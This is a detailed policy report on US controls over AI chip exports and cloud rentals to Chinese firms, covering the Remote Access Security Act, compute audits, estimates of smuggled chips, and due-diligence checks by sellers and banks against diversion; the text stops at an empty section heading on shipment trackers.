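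Avellar and Grunewald write that, as of July 2026, the EAR did not regulate cloud access directly, but BIS could restrict some of it in two ways. It could attach conditions to chip export licences, as it did in January 2026 when it required Chinese buyers of H200s to screen their remote users. It could also restrict the activities of US persons, including American citizens and companies wherever they are. BIS has determined that a US person may need a licence to provide services for training an AI model if that person knows the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation headquartered in a D:5 country. An American engineer at a Malaysian neocloud could break this rule without any chip moving. The government would have to prove what the engineer knew, which is difficult if the tenant claims to be building, for example, a chatbot.

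The November rule changed this only for rentals abroad above 12 million TPP. Rentals inside the United States remain lawful at any size unless another prohibition applies, because a sale to a company operating there is not an export, even if its parent is foreign. The American subsidiary of a Chinese company can therefore buy chips that the company's Malaysian subsidiary would need a licence to buy.

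The table labels the best-documented cases according to BIS's published position at the time of each deal. That position is now less secure. Morrison Foerster warns that the November rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely.

| Renter | Provider | Chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | A data centre in Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | Lawful when reported in November 2025; now needs a licence |
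| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s, for $1.2 billion | Lawful when agreed in December 2025; now needs a licence |
| ByteDance, through Spring | Nscale, in Norway | More than 2,000 B200s | Lawful before November 2026; now needs a licence unless exempt |
| ByteDance | American cloud companies | About 60,000 Blackwell chips (estimate) | Lawful; outside the November rule |
| Chinese customers of Megaspeed | Data centres in Southeast Asia | Not public | Disputed |

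Tan details the INF Tech and Tencent deals. All of the foreign deals far exceed the new limit. Tencent's 15,000 B200s have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 540 million, 45 times the limit. ByteDance might not need a licence for Norway if it uses the chips only for recommender systems, which the rule exempts.

The Megaspeed dispute is mainly about where the servers went. The company sold Chinese firms computing power from chips in Malaysia and elsewhere, which was lawful in itself. Singapore's government confirmed in November 2026 that it had investigated "potential false declarations" about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A neocloud can easily serve as cover for smuggling because it has a real reason to order thousands of chips and real tenants in China.

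### The Remote Access Security Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS require licences for remote access and punish violations, as it does for exports. The Act defines remote access as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item under US jurisdiction from a different location. It covers access on "a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", so carelessness could be enough. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that controls would require a finding that use of the item could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

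The Act would not itself ban any rental, since BIS would still have to write the rules. Its main addition to current law would be authority over remote access to chips in US data centres. The November rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer chips, so it does not cover a chip that an American company buys and keeps in Texas. Under the Act, BIS could require a licence before a Chinese customer uses that chip remotely.

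The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in December 2025 (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supports the idea but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

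The bill was not law in early December 2026, and press accounts do not list it among the chip bills in the defence package. A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

### Stolen and fraudulently opened accounts

A thief can run jobs on someone else's cloud account with a stolen password or access key, or open an account under a false name and never pay. Both are crimes regardless of export rules. In 2024, for example, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Charles Parks with opening accounts under several names and company identities, obtaining more than $3.5 million of computing from two providers, and using it to mine about $1 million of cryptocurrency. He pleaded guilty.

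This method suits small jobs much better than training a large model. Providers usually limit how many AI chips a new account can use, and the owner of a stolen account sees the bill. At $3 an hour per chip, renting 1,000 H200s for 90 days would cost about $6.5 million, nearly twice what Parks took over several months. A developer that can pay has little reason to steal, since it can rent the same chips through a subsidiary.

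### Identifying a hidden customer

A cloud provider has an advantage over a chip seller because, after the sale, it can still see who logs in and how much computing power they use, and it can stop the service. It should start by establishing who owns the customer, who pays, and whether the customer will resell the computing power. A reseller's name on the contract doesn't identify the companies behind it. Under the November rule, overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies have to identify their end users.

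Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the provider ask what the customer will use the compute for, and that an independent auditor compare the answer with business registries and annual reports. A biology laboratory with unusually high use would warrant further review. They consider this check weak on its own, because a well-funded group can set up or buy a company whose business would explain heavy use.

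A customer can hide its location with a virtual private network, which makes its traffic seem to come from another country, so a login address in Singapore is weak evidence of where the customer is. Links between accounts are harder to disguise. Two customers that pay from the same bank account, use the same administrator's address or read from the same stored data are probably one customer. Accounts that start and stop large jobs at the same time are also suspicious.

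These methods matter most for providers with thousands of accounts. A neocloud that gets 73% of its revenue from one tenant can find that tenant without software, but it needs to ask who the tenant's parent company is. Its lenders and investors could ask the same question.

### Measuring the compute supplied

Identity checks do not establish how much a customer uses. For that, Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the compute that a provider supplies. The provider would collect allocation logs and billing records, calculate each customer's total and report it twice a year, using this formula:

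**FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips**

FLOP, or floating-point operations, measure how much arithmetic the chips perform. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a job achieves. A provider that cannot measure utilisation can assume a standard value or infer it from power consumption.

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H200s for 90 days. Nvidia lists the H200's peak rate as about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half its eight-bit rate. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, and 40% is a reasonable utilisation for a well-run training job.

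989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 1,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is close to what the Chinese developer DeepSeek needed to train its December 2024 model, V3, judging by the published size of the model and its training data.

If the customer rents 250 chips from each of four providers, under four names, each provider records about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Auditors who examined only customers above 10²⁴ FLOP would miss all four accounts. Each rental would also fall below the November threshold, because 250 H200s have a TPP of only 4 million, while a thousand have 15.8 million, which is over the limit.

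Splitting a single large training run between different companies' data centres slows it down or forces its developers to redesign it. Chips that train one model together exchange data constantly, and the links between these data centres are much slower than those inside one building. Small experiments, generating training data and answering users' questions slow down very little, because each server can work alone.

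A limit on capacity and a limit on total work also catch different customers. A company could rent 700 H200s, with a combined TPP of about 11.1 million, for a year and stay under the November threshold. At 40% utilisation it would get 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times as much as the 90-day job that needs a licence. A company that used 1,000 chips at four providers in turn, for about three weeks each, would stay under a 10²⁴ FLOP limit on total work at each provider but exceed the capacity limit every time.

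Finding a split job requires adding up the providers' figures and recognising that the four names belong to one customer, and Avellar and Grunewald think this would probably require providers to share information. They rate the audits as moderately effective, but this is a judgement, not a test result. The figures also come from the provider, which may be protecting its best customer. An auditor can check them against the electricity bill, since 1,000 H200s under heavy load draw more than a megawatt.

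### Two proposals from 2024

The US government considered making some of these checks compulsory. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to ensure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

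In September 2024 BIS proposed requiring regular reports from the developers of the most powerful models and the owners of the largest clusters. The reports would have covered development work, cybersecurity and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to BIS's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The threshold for a cluster was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H200s. Tencent's chips in Japan reach about a third of that. Officials would have learned about the largest American projects, but the reports would have done little to expose a hidden tenant, a problem the January proposal addressed much more directly.

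Neither proposal became a binding rule. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which had prompted the September proposal and part of the January one. The identity checks also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so his administration could have completed them. In May 2026 King wrote that, as far as King knew, providers did not share with the government any figures they had on how much compute Chinese companies rented.

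### Privacy, cost and the case for leaving the cloud open

Cloud providers generally say that they do not monitor what their customers run, partly to protect privacy. An audit of compute does not require such monitoring, because it uses billing records rather than the customer's code or data. Those records are still sensitive, since a competitor could use them to tell when a company is training a new model. Exemptions for particular uses raise further privacy concerns, because a provider has to learn something about the work itself to confirm that a Chinese tenant is running a recommender system and not training a chatbot. A rule based only on the customer's identity and the number of chips would intrude less, but it would also restrict harmless uses.

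Cost is the more serious objection for small providers. BIS has too few staff to vet tenants, so providers would do most of the vetting and lose some customers. Tan warns that foreign data centres might then choose Chinese chips. That risk seems limited for now, because Chinese suppliers have very few AI chips to spare for export, but it will grow as they make more. A threshold spares small customers the checks but makes it easier to avoid them by splitting a job. Host countries also object to American rules about who may use data centres on their soil, and they would lose revenue.

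A single rental can be large enough to matter, though some doubt it. Tan describes INF Tech's 2,300 chips as enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one, which understates the risk. If they are B200s, the formula gives about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days, roughly five times what DeepSeek-V3 took. The leading models of 2026 need far more, but a start-up could use that much to train a capable model of its own.

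There is also a strategic argument for letting Chinese developers rent chips from US cloud providers. American intelligence agencies can legally collect information from these providers about foreigners abroad, so the rentals may show them what Chinese developers are doing. Washington could also keep the option of cutting off access as a threat, while actually doing so might provoke Beijing to restrict rare earths again, as it did in 2025. Supporters of controls reply that banning a chip's sale but allowing its rental makes no sense, and that the rented compute helps Chinese developers catch up in the meantime. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the amount of intelligence the rentals yield is not public.

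Tan also warns that restricting only foreign data centres, as the November rule later did, encourages Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead. That might suit officials who mainly want to monitor Chinese developers, but it would do little for those who want the developers to have less compute. To prevent such rentals, they would need something like the Remote Access Security Act.

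## How much hardware is diverted

Nobody has counted the AI chips smuggled into China, so researchers estimate the number from exposed schemes, sellers' claims, audits and customs records. The most detailed estimate is from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's AI compute. It gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, or from about a fifth of China's compute to more than half. The estimate covers only chips physically in China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

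### Counting sellers

An earlier estimate came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. Their median estimate was 140,000 chips, worth several billion dollars. That would be about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, and 6% of its compute for running finished models.

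Grunewald and Fist made their estimate mainly by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each sold. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 sellers advertising restricted chips in China and spoken to 25. Grunewald and Fist assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. Using numbers near the geometric mean of each range, 75 sellers with sales of 1,600 chips a year each would sell 120,000 chips a year in total.

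The model also allows for a route in which one to ten cloud companies each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year in South and Southeast Asia and divert at least 40% of them. Grunewald and Fist gave only a 20% chance that smugglers were using this route as well as the small sellers. That now looks low, at least for 2025, because the largest alleged cases involve big corporate buyers.

The weakest input is sales per seller. News reports suggested an average of about 200 chips a year, but they also described single deals of more than 2,000. Online listings help only a little. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings on three Chinese platforms and inferred a stock of around 100,000 chips, apparently by assuming that every listing had as much stock as some sellers on one forum claimed to have. Some listings are probably fake, and the biggest sellers may not advertise.

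Their own forecasts have varied widely, which shows how little the evidence constrains the answer. Their October 2023 paper (CNAS, 2023) guessed that hundreds of chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would reach China that year. It gave even odds that a concerted effort would move more than 12,500 in 2024. Their later median estimate for 2024 is eleven times that number.

### Scaling up from known cases

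Epoch AI started from a list of alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and press investigations. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. A B200 counts as a little over two H100s, and an older A100 as about a third of one. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, at 141,000 and 111,000 H100-equivalents, make up 89% of the computing power. The Super Micro figure may be high because it implies a price of about $250,000 per eight-chip server, and a higher price would mean fewer chips for the same $2.5 billion.

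Some allegations will turn out to be false, and some schemes never come to light. Epoch AI therefore discounts the list and then divides by a detection rate, the share of all smuggled compute that investigators or journalists have found. A simplified version of the calculation, using the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for each of the two big cases, goes like this:

1. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China. Three quarters of 141,000 is about 106,000.
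2. It assumes that between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. Half of 111,000 is about 56,000.
3. The other cases add about 30,000, which brings the total to 192,000.
4. Epoch AI treats reports as about 80% accurate, which leaves 154,000.
5. Its median detection rate is about 25%, and 154,000 ÷ 0.25 is about 614,000.

| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
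| 80% | 192,000 |
| 25% | 614,000 |
| 12.5% | 1,230,000 |
| 10% | 1,540,000 |

Halving the detection rate doubles the total. Epoch AI's full simulation of these cases gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate accounts for nearly all of the spread. The report's main text gives a range of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but a footnote gives 10% to 60%.

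Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), reasoning that investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments. That is plausible, but a smuggler who keeps staff and money outside the United States may be much harder to catch than a tax evader. An analyst who keeps the rate at 25% will also raise the estimated total by four times the size of each new scheme that prosecutors expose, even though those chips were already in China. The analyst should probably raise the detection rate instead.

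The calculation above also depends heavily on the disputed case of Megaspeed. It gives about 435,000 if none of the company's chips went to China and 790,000 if all the missing ones did.

Epoch AI made a second estimate by counting sellers, as Grunewald and Fist had, and got 700,000. It combined this with the case-based figure to reach 660,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, had published a figure of 452,000 in April 2025. The three totals are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS assumptions about sellers. An error in those assumptions would affect all three.

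### Market values, tenders and court cases

Journalists usually report the dollar value of diverted chips. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge to estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Contracts are better evidence than online listings because they record an agreed price and quantity. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion to about 24,000 chips.

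That conversion depends on the mark-up. Epoch AI thinks black-market prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. It lists one order of about 2,000 chips that would have cost $50 million from the manufacturer and sold for $103 million in China. Dividing that sale total by the manufacturer's price per chip would give about twice the actual number of chips. However, Grunewald and Fist found reports from 2024 that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones. The Financial Times total may also include servers from the Super Micro case, so adding the two figures could count the same machines twice.

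The Information, a technology news site, reported a much larger figure, cited in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). It said that Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more chips than in all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined. The claim comes from two people who know Alice Huang, and it is unclear how far these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

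Counts based on official documents are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

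Totals drawn from indictments depend on which allegations the analyst counts. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds up four American cases from the past year. Its total is consistent with counting only the $510 million of Super Micro shipments that prosecutors specifically tie to China. Counting the full $2.5 billion of purchases would bring the total to almost $3 billion. Both totals consist mostly of unproven allegations and include some hardware that agents stopped.

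### Comparing sales with installations

An auditor can also compare what a customer bought with what is in its data centres. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found about 86,000 when it audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request. Epoch AI's figure for Megaspeed is based on the 50,000 missing chips.

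Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but as of Grunewald's November article it had not said how many it found there. Jensen Huang said in October 2026 that Nvidia had "counted every one", according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

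A gap like this can have an innocent explanation. New servers often wait in storage until a building has power, and a first audit can miss a site. An audit can also overcount, because an auditor who counts boxes may include replicas. Nvidia could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how many chips it found at each site and how its staff identified them.

Electricity demand provides a cruder check. The main buyer in the Super Micro case was reportedly a Bangkok firm, OBON. Grunewald calculates that its $2.5 billion of servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts, while all of Thailand's data centres together have a few hundred. Most of the servers were therefore probably not running in Thailand, but where they went cannot be worked out from this estimate.

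### Trade statistics

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The two figures should be roughly equal. Smuggling could explain the gap of about $3 billion. Smugglers have good reason to mislead Malaysian customs but less reason to mislead Chinese customs, since selling these chips is legal in China. At $31,000 to $42,000 per chip, the price range implied by other cases, $3 billion would buy 70,000 to 100,000 chips.

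There are ordinary explanations too. Customs offices may classify the same machine differently, and China may list Malaysia as the origin of servers that arrived through Hong Kong. Some of the servers may also contain no restricted chips. But the method misses anything that smugglers mislabel at both ends and chips that travel through other countries. It is most useful for showing investigators which routes to examine.

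A surge in imports is weaker evidence of diversion. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reported that Malaysia imported about $6.45 billion of AI chips and similar processors in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. But Malaysia was also building many data centres, and without matching export or installation records, the import figure doesn't show how much of the hardware was installed there and how much was shipped on to other countries.

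The amount Nvidia bills to customers in Singapore is almost no guide to smuggling, because companies often handle their invoices there and have the goods sent elsewhere. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue. Grunewald and Fist inferred from that percentage that a fair share of the chips was going to China. But less than 2% of Nvidia's revenue came from shipments to Singapore, as Caro (2026) points out in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*.

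### The estimates compared

| Source | Period | Chips | Value | Share of China's AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | Several billion dollars | 10% of training compute acquired that year |
| Epoch AI, cases and sellers | 2024–2025 | 466,000, or 660,000 H100-equivalents | Not given | About a third |
| Epoch AI, trade data | 2024–2025, through Malaysia | 70,000–100,000 at the prices above | About $3 billion | Not given |
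| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | About 24,000 | $1 billion | Not given |
| The Information | Not given | 240,000 | At least $7.5 billion | Not given |
| C4ADS, tenders | July 2025 to January 2026 | 56 | $1.7 million | Negligible |

The rows overlap, so they cannot be added. None of the broad estimates covers 2026. Epoch AI thinks the amount of computing power smuggled tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because the US government restricted the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, in April 2025. The prosecutions since then may have slowed the smuggling.

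### What Nvidia has said

For years Nvidia disputed that its chips were being diverted. In May 2025 the AI developer Anthropic cited two customs cases, one of which involved 70 graphics cards packed with live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed such stories as "tall tales", according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China*. The same month Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's Blackwell systems weighed nearly two tonnes. The weight argument was poor, because freight companies move heavier things every day. A Gigabyte system with 72 Blackwell chips has since reportedly turned up in a Shanghai data centre.

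By June 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was arguing that smuggling did not work as a way to build data centres (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*). In September, *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it "indisputable" that AI chips were reaching China and other unauthorised countries, but said the exact volume was unknown.

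Huang conceded the point under oath in December, first to House members and then at the Senate hearing. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he says he has "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling". He still maintains that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. Nvidia has not published its own estimate, although it has better sales and support records than any outside researcher.

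### Whether the amount matters

Diversion is arguably minor. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3% of global AI compute, roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the end of 2025. These chips are also scattered among many buyers, who cannot count on Nvidia for repairs, which makes large clusters harder to build and run.

The number of smuggled chips looks large relative to China's own supply. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China in the first eleven months after Washington agreed to allow them, while Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 alone is 280,000 chips. Grunewald thinks that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

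There is some evidence that serious developers use smuggled hardware. Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes the documents. Single orders can also be large. One broker told The Information about an order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese company, more than twice the number needed to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in 90 days.

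How much the total matters depends on what the controls are for. If they are meant to keep China's overall compute well below America's, the difference between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents is very important, and better estimates would be worth paying for. If they are meant to keep chips from military laboratories, even the 56 that C4ADS found count as a failure, because most of the institutions that bought them have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry.

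## Checking buyers, documents, payments and shipments

Diversion is easiest to stop before delivery, while the seller still has the servers and can decline the order. The seller has the buyer's answers and documents, banks see the payments, and carriers and customs offices handle the shipments, but nobody sees all of this.

An invented order shows what each of them could notice. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur, founded in March 2025, asks an American server builder for 200 eight-chip H200 servers at $350,000 each, $70 million in total. The reseller says a local cloud start-up will run them in a data centre in Johor. The data centre has 1.2 megawatts of power. A trading company in Hong Kong will pay the deposit.

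### When a seller has to ask questions

A seller breaks the rules if it ships the servers with "knowledge" that they will go on to China without a licence. Under the EAR, knowledge includes certainty, near-certainty and "an awareness of a high probability". Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregarded facts or avoided learning them, according to BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Issues New Guidance to Financial Institutions* (2024). BIS attaches no percentage to "high probability", so with $70 million at stake, there is room to argue over whether the seller had knowledge.

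An annex to the regulations, BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, sets out the procedure:

1. The seller looks for red flags in the information that reaches it. Examples include vague delivery dates, a freight company as the final destination, and a buyer who turns down routine installation or offers cash where financing is normal.
2. If it finds none, it may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to verify it.
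3. If it finds one, it must ask about the end use, the end user and the destination.
4. It then weighs everything again. If the answers explain the red flag, the sale can go ahead.
5. If they do not, the seller should drop the sale or send BIS what it knows, usually as a licence application, and wait.

A buyer who raises no suspicion therefore avoids most of the checks. The seller may also repeat the customer's statements in its filings. The Malaysian order needs a licence under the November 2026 rule, but BIS officials could have little more than the reseller's account to review.

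Under the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security now requires chip exporters and data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including on any direct or indirect Chinese ownership, to comply with the new control on data centres. The licence requirement still depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster.

A company may not avoid information, a practice BIS calls self-blinding, so it may not tell its sales staff to steer customers away from discussing where the servers will end up. BIS usually treats such a policy as an aggravating factor when it penalises a violation. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, so a salesperson who hears something worrying needs a way to report it to someone senior outside the sales team.

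### Checking the buyer

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) lists eleven further red flags for AI chips and checks for sellers to make on new customers. The guidance is only advice, but a seller who ignored it would find it hard to claim later that nothing had looked wrong.

The seller can first check that the reseller is a real business by asking for its business licence, looking at its website and finding out what is at its address. BIS's warning signs include a virtual office, a telephone number from the wrong country, and a website whose English version differs from its versions in other languages. Another is that the customer never received AI chips before October 2022, when the controls began. This sign applies to the Kuala Lumpur reseller, which did not exist then, but it also applies to every honest cloud company founded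 since. It is therefore a poor reason to refuse a sale, though the seller should still ask questions.

The seller next needs to find the beneficial owners, the people or companies that ultimately own or control the buyer. Suppose a Singapore holding company wholly owns the reseller, and a company in Shenzhen owns the holding company. The ultimate parent is then in China, and BIS would review the sale under a presumption of denial. The reseller's own registration papers might name only the Singapore company, so the seller has to look up that company in Singapore's registry to find its owner. If the reseller will not say where its parent is, that is a red flag.

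Screening means comparing all these names with the government's lists of restricted parties. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can receive specified American goods only under a licence. The Commerce Department combines its lists with those of the Treasury and State Departments in one searchable file. A new company is unlikely to be on any of them, so the useful matches are often indirect. BIS tells sellers to look for customers that share an address or senior managers with a listed company.

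BIS's Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the list restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. BIS suspended the rule that November and later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Until then, a listed owner is a reason to look for red flags but does not automatically restrict the subsidiary. The suspension leaves a smaller gap for AI chips than for other goods, because the headquarters requirement already covers a company whose ultimate parent is in China, listed or not.

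Finally, the order has to fit the business. The 200 servers use about ten kilowatts each, so they need about two megawatts before cooling. The Johor data centre could run 120 at most. BIS lists a data centre without enough power, cooling or space as a red flag. It advises sellers to get a signed statement from the data centre that it can run the servers and that the end user may operate there, and it also recommends a site visit or an independent auditor. Comparing the servers' power needs with the data centre's supply is probably the best check on the invented order, because it takes the seller a minute and a grid connection is hard to fake.

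BIS separately asks for extra scrutiny of data centres of ten megawatts or more, because they could train large models for Chinese customers. The Johor site is far smaller than that. A seller that looked closely only at large sites would miss an order whose servers were never meant to run at the stated address.

Avellar and Grunewald describe current KYC checks as mostly collecting names, addresses and financial statements. For high-risk orders, they propose a more thorough check in which the seller would record each owner's percentage stake and use a commercial service such as WireScreen to search corporate filings for links to restricted companies. These services may miss a recent change of ownership in a country with a poor registry, because they depend on the data available. The check also ends at the sale, so the seller would not learn from it if someone bought the reseller a month later.

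Under the proposal, independent auditors would check that sellers had done this work. The audits are aimed more at careless or dishonest sellers than at buyers. If a sales manager had approved the Malaysian order without these checks, an auditor would find no ownership search in the file and nothing about the missing power. Sellers would have to report which customers had bought enough chips to need an audit, so a dishonest seller could avoid one by leaving customers out of its report. BIS could look for such omissions by comparing the reports with its own licence and shipment records. BIS currently has no system for accrediting auditors.

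### Matching the documents

Different companies produce documents for each shipment, and an auditor can compare them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final building, much as certification schemes trace timber or palm oil. The auditor would start with the authorisation and sales documents, then check that the chips moved as declared.

In the invented order, the documents might look like this:

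| Document | Who produces it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Export licence | BIS | 200 servers for the start-up, at the Johor address |
| Export filing | The seller or its freight company, before departure | 200 servers worth $70 million, going to Malaysia |
| Commercial invoice | The seller | 200 servers, billed to the reseller |
| Air waybill | The carrier | 26 tonnes, for delivery to a freight company near Kuala Lumpur |
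| Warehouse record | The receiving site | 120 servers received in Johor |

The first three agree. The waybill has the right weight, at 130 kilograms per server, but the wrong address, and the warehouse record is 80 servers short. Both discrepancies may be innocent, since freight companies often receive goods for a customer and the other 80 servers could be waiting for a second truck. The auditor would ask for the second delivery receipt and the serial numbers of the 80 servers, then ask why anyone would send more servers to a building that can power only 120.

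A small random sample will usually detect a large shortfall but can easily miss a small one. If 80 of 200 servers are missing, an auditor who traces ten at random has only a 0.5% chance of picking ten that arrived. If only ten are missing, that chance rises to about 59%. A buyer who diverts a few machines from each order would therefore usually pass an audit of this size.

Both figures depend on the warehouse keeping honest records and the auditor being able to see them. That access is doubtful once a foreign reseller owns the goods. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use these checks mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. BIS already has the authority to review such documents, but they found it unclear how systematically it does so.

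In the alleged Super Micro scheme, an auditor who stopped at the first delivery would have found matching papers.

### What banks can see

Suppose the Hong Kong trading company pays a $21 million deposit. The seller should ask why, since that company has no stated part in the deal. But only the company's bank can see whether the money came from mainland China two days earlier. Neither of BIS's two lists of red flags for sellers mentions third-party payers, though BIS presents both as examples, not complete lists.

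Banks have duties of their own. The EAR forbid anyone to finance or service a controlled item with knowledge of a violation, and this covers foreign banks as well as American ones. BIS names four warning signs that it considers strong evidence of evasion:

- a customer refuses to give details of the end user, the end use or its own ownership;
- a party's name matches or resembles one on a restricted-party list;
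- a party shares an address with a company on certain lists, or uses an address that BIS has linked to diversion;
- a payment due from a country of concern moves at the last minute to another country or company.

Suppose the seller asks about the Hong Kong company, and the next day the reseller says that a firm in Singapore will pay instead. A bank would recognise the fourth sign only if it had seen the original instructions, because the Singapore transfer alone would give it no reason to worry.

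BIS recommends that banks screen a payment before it goes through only if it is cross-border and probably relates to exports, and only against BIS's most serious lists. Banks are supposed to check for other warning signs afterwards and refuse further business if they cannot resolve one. This later review works against a smuggler who places many orders, but it would come too late to stop a single $70 million purchase.

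A bank that finances the trade itself sees more of the transaction. Under a letter of credit, for example, it pays the seller only when it receives the agreed shipping documents, so it can compare the invoice and waybill with the payment. The law firm MassPoint notes that such banks may therefore have more "knowledge" in the legal sense. They can also ask for a copy of the export licence and use the application number to check the licence's status in a BIS database.

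American banks report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's financial crime unit. BIS and FinCEN first issued joint alerts about evasion of the controls on Russia, then extended them to the rest of the world in a notice of 6 November 2023. Abdelhady's *BIS Guidance to Financial Institutions* cites this notice, which gave banks a standard phrase, "FIN-2023-GLOBALEXPORT", to include in reports about export controls so that investigators can find them. BIS sometimes replies with information. If that information establishes that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, the bank has to stop providing services for the exports concerned.

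US law forbids a bank to tell the people involved in a transaction that it has filed a report about it, so the server builder may not know about the report and could ship the remaining machines after FinCEN has received it. This secrecy keeps suspects from learning of an investigation, but it also makes it hard for the bank and the server builder, which have the best evidence, to combine what they know.

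### Trackers in shipments

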